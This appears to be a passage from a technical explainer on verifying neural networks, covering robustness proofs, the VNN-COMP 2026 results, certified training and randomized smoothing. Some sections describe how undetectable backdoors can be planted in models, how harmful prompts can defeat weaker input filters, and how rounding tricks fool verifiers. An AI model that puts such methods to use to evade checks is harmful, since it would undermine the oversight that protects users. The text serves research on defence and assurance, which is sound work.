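Verifiers can treat pixel values as continuous and cover a whole range of them because the steps between values are so small, but there are no intermediate values between two words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a verifier can define a box around those numbers, but almost every point in the box corresponds to no text. If the model fails at such a point, the verifier can't certify the box, even if the model handles every real prompt in it correctly.

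Text also has no agreed measure of distance under which nearby inputs have the same meaning. Changing pixel values by 8/255 won't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. But changing one word turns "take two tablets" into "take twenty tablets", while "swallow a pair of pills" means nearly the same thing as "take two tablets" and shares no words with it. An input set defined by the number of changed words would therefore include prompts that need a different answer and leave out many that need the same one.

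Measuring distance between embeddings doesn't solve this. Lipschitz bounds limit how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these bounds depend on distances between embeddings, which don't match differences between strings of text. The bounds also become more pessimistic with each layer, and enforcing them prevents a model from focusing sharply on particular tokens, which some tasks require.

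The competition's safeNLP cases are an attempt to work around these problems. Their designers took sentences from two collections, one about whether a chatbot is human and the other about medical queries. They generated variants meant to preserve each sentence's meaning, converted every variant into 30 numbers, and defined the smallest box containing each group of variants. The task was to prove that a small classifier gives the correct label everywhere in a box. The two best programs settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 boxes safe and finding a failure in the other 662. But the proofs cover only rewordings that fall inside the boxes, and the failures may be at points that match no sentence.

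Inputs of unlimited length create a different obstacle. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* considers recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time while keeping a running memory. It proves that no program can decide, for every such network, whether some string scores at least one half. The result depends on allowing strings of any length. If length is capped, there are finitely many strings, so a program could in principle check them all, but there would usually be far too many to check in practice.

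The specification is also harder to write for a language model. For an image classifier, it is a short list of inequalities between scores, but nobody has a comparable definition of "harmful output". Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, notes that good and bad behaviour have no universal definition for language models, and relies instead on the policy of whoever runs the system. Policies still leave ambiguous cases. Vassilev's example is a question about how people break banks' encryption, which could concern history, academic cryptography or a planned attack.

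If a second model classifies outputs as harmful or harmless, a proof guarantees only that this model classifies the output as harmless, and the classification may be wrong. Exact rules are more realistic for narrower questions, such as which files an agent's program may delete.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who trains a model can also deliberately make its worst case hard to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly keeps the ability to change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly.

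One backdoor construction works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already depends on. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, and producing one requires a secret key. For someone who can query the original and altered models but not look inside them, finding even one input on which the models differ would be as hard as forging a signature. The altered model therefore performs almost as well as the original on average and passes any practical amount of testing. But its worst-case accuracy is zero if the set of variations considered for each input includes the signed version.

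Someone who can read the network might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete network and its training data. It works only for certain simple training methods that use random features, and it relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Under those conditions, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

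This result limits proofs as well as tests. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network on an input set that contains the altered input. If an efficient verifier of this kind regularly certified the clean networks, its certificates would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So an efficient, sound verifier must fail to certify almost all the clean networks in this family, including any that are robust.

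The theorem doesn't apply to verifiers with unlimited time, and the version that hides the backdoor from someone who has the full network doesn't cover every training method. A customer can still ask for a network designed to be easy to certify and reject one that comes without certificates. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the input can neutralize a backdoor if the change that triggers it is small compared with the noise.

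### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers often place a separate program that uses less computation in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under two assumptions, that for some language models an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from ordinary ones. The assumptions are that the filter has less computing time than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic tool that seals a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, which extra processors can't speed up. The paper also proves a related result for filters on outputs, in a more specific setting.

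A filter that can't distinguish two kinds of prompts must block both at nearly the same rate. If it stops 99% of the disguised harmful prompts, it also stops about 99% of the ordinary prompts they resemble. A system can therefore still be safe if it refuses too many ordinary prompts, or if it accepts only a short list of fixed requests, which gives an attacker no way to disguise a harmful prompt. The result doesn't rule out filters with as much computing power as the model, or safeguards that use the model's internal workings.

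Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe. This is a reasonable claim about the worst case, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat every weak filter, not that any particular commercial model does. A filter that stops most of the harmful requests people make can still be worth using.

### Vassilev's Gödel-style argument

Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, whatever the design of the AI system. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev assumes that AI systems and their guardrails work by computation, that prompts can be of any length, and that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Vassilev also treats guardrails as a checker that accepts a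 statement only after verifying a proof of it. Under Vassilev's definition, an aligned system must also process acceptable prompts, so a system that refuses everything doesn't count as aligned.

The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". For any n, this is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one such statement for a very large n. A program could then search through all the blocked prompts and possible proofs until it found a prompt x with a valid proof, and output x. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, this program would contain only the number n, and even one million takes just 20 bits to write down. The program would therefore be much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement it found a proof of. So once n is large enough,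 the checker can't verify a proof of any of these statements, although many of them are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to decide whether to block the prompt. A system that refuses everything is a counterexample. No prompt can get past it, yet the proof still applies, because no step uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts. The proof also applies to a policy of blocking every prompt that contains a digit, which a very short program can enforce perfectly.

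Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. This version assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than harmful prompts, but a single rule can cover an enormous number of prompts. If the number of possible prompts is finite, a perfect filter also exists in principle, namely a complete list of the prompts to block. Limited resources, not incompleteness, would prevent anyone from writing or storing such a list.

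*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. On June 9, NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules. NIST added that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, so defenders can still make their systems harder to exploit. It recommended that organizations constantly search for new harmful prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible for any system that accepts open-ended text, but the case for it rests on successful attacks and the difficulty of defining harm, not on Gödel's theorem.

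## How can a bound be proved for a neural network?

To cover every input in a set at once, a verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x from −1 to 1.

One of the two terms is always 0 and the other is |x|, so f(x) = |x|, and its true maximum is 1. A verifier has to derive this from the weights.

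### Intervals and splitting

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time.

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. A ReLU turns negative values into 0, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is valid, but it is twice the true maximum. For f to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Intervals can't rule this out, because after the first step they no longer include the information that both ReLUs depend on the same x. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that this "dependency problem" can make intervals greatly overestimate the output range of complex functions. But propagating intervals is fast, taking about as much work as running the network twice.

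Splitting the input range gives a better bound. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and f lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and f again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every possible x, so one split at zero lowers the upper bound to 1.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation gets the same answer without splitting, because it keeps track of x. Instead of two numbers, each unit gets two straight-line functions of its input, one that is never below the unit's output and one that is never above it. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The straight line that joins the ends of its graph is never below the graph, so

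ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU in the example has z = x and the second has z = −x, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, which can't happen with interval arithmetic. For the lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works because it never rises above the ReLU. Setting α to 0 for both units gives f(x) ≥ 0. In larger networks, the best α differs from unit to unit, and the leading verifiers search for good values.

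If a ReLU's input is never negative or never positive, the unit is linear throughout the input set and needs no approximation. Only the others, called unstable, make the bound looser. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a slightly bigger network as their running example:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

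The first ReLU is stable and the second is unstable. The true maximum is 2, but interval bounds give 3 and the straight-line bound above gives 2.5. This time linear bounds also need a split to reach 2, and the useful place to split is the unstable ReLU. When x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, g equals 2x₁, and when it is at most 0, g equals x₁ + x₂, so g cannot exceed 2 in either case.

### Branch and bound

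Branch and bound turns these steps into a complete method. The verifier keeps a list of regions it hasn't settled, starting with the whole input set. It calculates a bound for a region and drops the region if the bound proves the property there. Otherwise it checks some inputs from the region for violations. If it finds none, it splits the region in two and adds both parts to the list.

Suppose the verifier uses intervals to check that f(x) stays below 1.5. The bound for the whole range is 2, which is too high to prove the property. After one split, the bound for each half is 1, so the list is empty and the property is proved. If the property is instead that f(x) stays below 0.9, a bound of 1 is too high to remove either half from the list. The verifier might then split the right half at 0.5. The part from 0 to 0.5 has a bound of 0.5, so it is removed. In the part from 0.5 to 1, trying x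 = 0.95 gives an output of 0.95, which disproves the property.

The number of splits depends on how close the property is to failing, how loose the bounds are, and what the verifier splits. Verifiers can split the input ranges of a network with five inputs, but an image has thousands of pixel values, so for image classifiers they usually split the unstable ReLUs instead. Each of these splits fixes one ReLU as on or off, so the search must eventually end, but it may take far too long, as the NP-hardness of the problem suggests.

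### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks have been the standard test of these methods since 2017. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible pieces of advice, and the lowest score determines which one is given.

Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Such a property covers a range of flight situations, which makes it more useful to an engineer than a statement about tiny changes to one recorded situation. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 cases.

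Some of these cases once took days, but in 2026 three programs settled them all with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning program took 2.4 seconds on the first case. The counterexamples are as informative as the proofs, since they show that the network failed to meet its designers' requirements in a quarter of the cases.

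### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, runs them on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 24 sets of cases. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing for a case it left undecided. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 94% of the time. The best verifier on each set got 100 points for that set, and the others got points in proportion to their scores.

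α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 and solved 3,164 cases, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It also won the year before, when seven tools were ranked instead of thirteen. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a step its developers had just added, which rules out parts of a region before splitting it further. This step cut the total running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

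Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 solved cases, far ahead of third place at 1,814 points. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, while the winner gave one. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. It combines several published methods with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new.

An entrant called SuperSimple shows how much branching adds. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds once, without branching. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 cases and the winner proved 121. On ACAS Xu, it managed 54 of the 139 proofs. On image classifiers for CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), it proved nothing, while the winner proved 127 cases. The CIFAR-100 result exaggerates the difference, because the set's designers had removed the images that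 plain linear bounds could handle.

Some entrants also gave wrong answers:

| Program | Place | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 |
| Act | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 |
| CORA | 6 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

These figures overstate the number of false proofs, since a missing or faulty counterexample also counts as an error. Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT came fourth despite 94 errors because 86 of them were in a single set of cases, and a program can't score below zero on a set.

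The opposite problem is harder to see because the organizers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claim that a property holds unless another program produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none of them violates it. This doesn't prove the property, and SobolBox's developer describes such answers as unsound. The competition still accepted 204 of these answers, 115 of them for ACAS Xu. Most were surely right, but the competition's count of "proofs" includes any claim that no other program refuted.

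### Large networks and narrow properties

A network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | What had to hold | Proved | Disproved | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The right kind of advice over a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
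| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 18 |

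For the indoor recognition networks, a "tiny" movement is roughly a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera routinely moves more than that. The 18 proofs for VGGNet16 show that linear bounds can be carried through a very large network, but each proof covers only small changes to one photograph.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they multiply computed values together and use nonlinear functions other than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition classify CIFAR-10 images. To make verification possible, their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

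Nobody could check Act's claim to have proved all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. The designers of the set had left out images for which they could find an adversarial example, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Act gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its extra 77 proofs deserve some suspicion.

### Training networks that are easy to certify

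A network trained in the ordinary way usually has many unstable ReLUs and loose bounds. Certified training makes the bound part of what the network learns. Let mᵢ be the score of the correct label minus the score of label i. During training, interval propagation gives a lower limit for each mᵢ over all the permitted changes to an image. Calculating the loss from these lower limits gives a number that is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. An attack gives a number that is no higher than it:

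loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds.

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst inputs an attack finds, so it may leave failures that the attack missed. Certified training minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, or a mixture of that bound and the attack loss. The best results come from plain intervals, although they are the loosest kind of bound. Training can partly compensate for the looseness, because weights that tighten the intervals also lower the loss.

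The price is accuracy on unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues give these results for networks of the same design, trained with a mixture of the two losses and then checked with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Test images and perturbation size | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
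| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Classifiers trained only for accuracy commonly label about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network certified at 2/255 makes about three times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs, and the one certified at 8/255 makes more than eight times as many. That many mistakes would rule out the second network for most uses, regardless of its guarantee.

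Better proofs would hardly help at 8/255, because only 1.3% of the images are unsettled. This network's worst-case accuracy on the test set can't be above 36.8%, so any higher result would require a different network. Better proofs could help more at 2/255, where the network's worst-case accuracy could be as high as 72.6%.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, examined whether the training methods have been improving. Most papers report a single setting for each method, although every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead automatically searched the settings of four methods and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. At a perturbation size of 2/255, newer methods did better than older ones and better than originally reported. At 8/255, the differences were modest. The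 original interval method from 2018 was still among the best for anyone who wanted higher standard accuracy, so progress at the larger size has largely stalled.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the field's habit of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, every method's trade-offs on CIFAR-10 got worse. In papers that follow this habit, certified accuracy is still a correct count of proofs for the test images, but it overstates what the method would achieve on new ones.

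Verifying the trained networks also takes a long time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for one method and 1,585 for another. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues would therefore rather see networks that can be verified quickly than ever longer time limits.

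### Rounding errors

The proofs described so far apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. Subtracting 2⁵³ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

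Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding can invalidate a guarantee. They found inputs to an already trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Many later verifiers allow for rounding by widening their bounds slightly. Szász and colleagues point out that this ensures the bounds contain the output of the exact network, but not necessarily that of the rounded version users run.

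To test how much this matters, they altered a handwriting classifier so that its behaviour depended on the computer's numerical precision. It classified 98.1% of the test digits correctly at one precision and 0.1% at the other. All ten verifier set-ups they tried certified some images on which the altered network would fail. They also built three networks whose behaviour depended on the order of addition. Every verifier detected the easiest of these and none detected the hardest, although the hardest behaved normally on every system they ran it on.

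Such a network has to be built on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only if the proven margin is close to zero, so a customer can ask for a margin well above zero. That isn't enough if the supplier is dishonest. Szász and colleagues think that a sound guarantee for the deployed network will need strong assumptions about the computer it runs on. If the precision, the rounding rule and the order of the steps are all fixed and known, interval propagation that follows the same steps bounds the actual output.

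Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years a counterexample counted even if it violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could correctly prove a property while another got credit for disproving it. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organizers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output then falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the program keeps its points, but the counterexample can't be used against another program's proof.

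### Bugs and checkable proofs

Anyone who relies on a verifier's answer also relies on its code, which is complicated. Two sets in the competition are designed to catch mistakes. One contains the logic puzzles encoded as networks, whose answers the designers know in advance. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on that set. The other, SoundnessBench, includes cases with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. The winner made its only error on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT made eight of its errors there. Developers can also check, with little computation, that the outputs of actual runs always fall inside the calculated bounds, as Act's developers do.

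Tests like these find some bugs but can't show that none are left. A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Counterexamples can already be checked this way. A proof that a property holds could list the splits and, for each final region, the lines used to bound each ReLU. In the first example above, the proof is two inequalities and a sum. The check wouldn't depend on how the verifier found the proof.

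For large networks the list of regions can be very long, so such proofs can take a lot of space to store and a long time to check. Ladner and colleagues cite several research projects on generating them and describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. Checkable proofs would be especially useful for a program like Vibecheck, because users could accept its results without trusting code that an AI system wrote.

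Athavale and colleagues instead used a proof assistant called Isabelle to check the core of the mathematics behind their verifier. This guards against a flaw in the method, though the code that implements it could still contain mistakes.

### Guarantees that cover all inputs

Most of the image proofs above are local. Each covers small changes to one test image, and the verifier has to start again for the next image. A proof also doesn't show that the network labels a new image correctly, only that small changes won't alter the label. Properties like those for ACAS Xu cover a larger region of inputs, but someone has to be able to specify that region and what the network should do in it.

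Global robustness requires small changes to be harmless everywhere in the input space. Taken literally, no useful classifier can satisfy this. Wherever one label gives way to another, there are two almost identical inputs on either side of the boundary that get different labels. Athavale and colleagues therefore add a condition about confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label. In their version, for all inputs x and x′ that differ by at most ε in each number:

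if the network's confidence is above τ on both x and x′, it gives them the same label.

A stricter version requires high confidence on only one of the two inputs.

Proving a bound on how much a network's output can change between two nearby inputs means bounding two runs of the network at once. Bounding each run separately can give a bound that is far too loose. For f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, each run's output lies between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1, however close the inputs are. Tracking the difference itself gives a tighter bound. If x and x′ differ by at most 0.1, each ReLU's output can change by at most 0.1, so this method bounds the difference between the two outputs of f at 0.2, though the true maximum is 0.1. Athavale and colleagues' program, TwoSafe, carries bounds on both runs and on their difference through the network together.

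Earlier programs for this property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved it for a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs that recognizes a wearer's activity from sensor data. The proof covers every sensor's full range. It took 11 seconds for changes of up to 1/200 of each sensor's range and a confidence threshold of 90%. At a threshold of 60%, TwoSafe found a counterexample. Two nearly identical readings can therefore get different labels with more than 60% confidence in each, but never with more than 90% in both.

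Depth makes the problem much harder. For one ACAS Xu network, with changes of at most 0.001 on the network's input scale, the proof took about two and a half minutes at a threshold of 99%, but nearly two hours and 168,798 splits at 60%. The "global" guarantee covered only a box in which three of the five inputs could vary slightly. On a particle classifier from CERN with only 80 ReLUs, TwoSafe timed out at thresholds of 60% and 70%.

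A high confidence threshold makes the proof easier partly because it weakens the claim. A network that is never more than 90% confident satisfies the property at a 90% threshold even if it is not robust. Global robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that gives every input the same label is globally robust.

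## How does adding random noise certify larger image classifiers?

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, whereas a verifier that calculates bounds has to handle every layer. Smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change the share of copies that get each label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much those shares can change.

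### From votes to a radius

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, added independently to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus noise. Suppose that this label has probability at least p, with p above 50%. Then g gives the same label to every image whose ℓ2 (straight-line) distance from x is less than

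R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and 2.33 for 99%. If q is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This equals the first formula when q = 1 − p.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

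1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 50%, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound on p is then about 99%, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

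Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius, because the sample could have missed some rare noise that changes the label. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n).

| Unanimous copies | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

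Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and adds only 0.26 to the radius. Certifying much larger changes therefore takes more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales a deterministic method to networks with billions of parameters, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim is overstated. When all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% without adding samples reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

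### Why the label can't change within the radius

The proof finds the worst base classifier consistent with the votes. Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "dog", and f labels 99% of the noisy copies of x "cat". If an attacker shifts x slightly, the noisy copies shift with it. The vote for "cat" falls fastest if the 1% of copies labelled "dog" are the ones farthest out in the direction of the shift, because that is where the shift adds the most probability. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 2.33σ from the original x, and labels everything beyond it "dog".

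For this classifier, the share of "cat" votes depends only on how far the shift moves the cloud towards the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the share falls from 99% to 91% after a shift of 0.5, to 63% after a shift of 1.0, and to 50% after a shift of 1.16. Any other f that starts with at least 99% "cat" votes keeps at least as large a share after a shift of the same size, so g can't change its answer for any shift smaller than 1.16. The number of pixels doesn't affect the calculation, because only the noise along the direction of the shift matters.

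Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone, since f might have that flat boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a larger radius by also using limits on how quickly the classifier's output can change near the image.

### How small the certified changes are

An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each on the scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by about two-thirds of a step, which is too small to see.

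By comparison, changing every value in an image of this size by 8 steps, the usual test for CIFAR-10, gives a distance of 12.2, more than six times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of about 194 from the original image and is obviously grainy. A network trained only on clean photographs often misclassifies such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

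### The certificate covers the smoothed classifier

The guarantee applies to g but not f. In the example, f may mislabel up to 1% of the noisy copies, and it could also fail on an image very close to x. A company that certifies g but then runs f once per image to save time has no guarantee.

Classifying each image with g requires a vote among noisy copies, but a prediction needs fewer copies than a certificate. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At σ = 0.25, it labeled 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. The chance that it returns a label different from g's is at most 0.1%.

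The certificate rules out a change in g's label, but an attacker may still be able to stop the system from answering. Near the edge of the certified radius, the two leading labels can be almost tied, and the procedure then often abstains. A system that must always answer therefore needs a wider margin.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues used it to reach a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the standard validation set would take 64 days, which helps explain why researchers usually test on 500 or 1,000.

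The largest improvement came from removing the noise before classifying. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. They ran it once on each noisy copy and passed the result to a standard classifier, without retraining either. At a radius of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy to 71.1%, 14 points above the best earlier result.

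Running two large models thousands of times is slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a single network to denoise and classify in one step (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025). Sun, Mao and Vechev kept the separate denoiser but chose the noise level for each image (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025).

| ImageNet results | Samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
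|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model, 2025 | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, larger model, 2025 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

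Each of the first four rows gives the best result at each radius from classifiers trained with different noise levels, so a single classifier may not achieve every result in a row. Sun and colleagues' row describes one system. Sample counts also understate the differences in computation, because the networks differ in size and Sun and colleagues need extra samples to choose the noise level.

The 2022 results are still the highest in the table at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. Lei and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3 points over Carlini and colleagues' method, but they compare against their own rerun of it with a smaller classifier, which scored 61.0% at 0.5 instead of 71.1%. Lei and colleagues' larger model is ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, but the best earlier results that Carlini and colleagues list at those radii are 39.8% and 30.4%, and a difference of two points on 500 test images could easily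 be chance.

The gain in speed is much clearer. On the same graphics card, Lei and colleagues' smaller model took 6 seconds per image, while their rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method took almost 4 minutes. A more elaborate denoising method took 52 minutes to reach 64.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

### Varying the noise

No single noise level works best at every radius. Sun and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 samples. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at 2.0, because the formula gives a radius of only 1.60 at that noise level even when the vote is unanimous. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 47.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 24.0% at 2.0.

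Choosing the noise level separately for each image could combine the advantages of both, but a small change to the image might then change the chosen level. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the chosen level is the same everywhere within the certified radius. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level, which gives the choice its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two chances of error are added.

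The extra step increased computing time by about 60%. The reported relative improvements on ImageNet, 8.6% to 17.1%, are over an earlier method that also adapts the noise. At a radius of 0.5, for example, certified accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.6%. The system still scored below fixed noise of σ = 0.5 at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and below fixed noise of σ = 1.0 at a radius of 2.0. It is a compromise for users who need one classifier for a range of radii.

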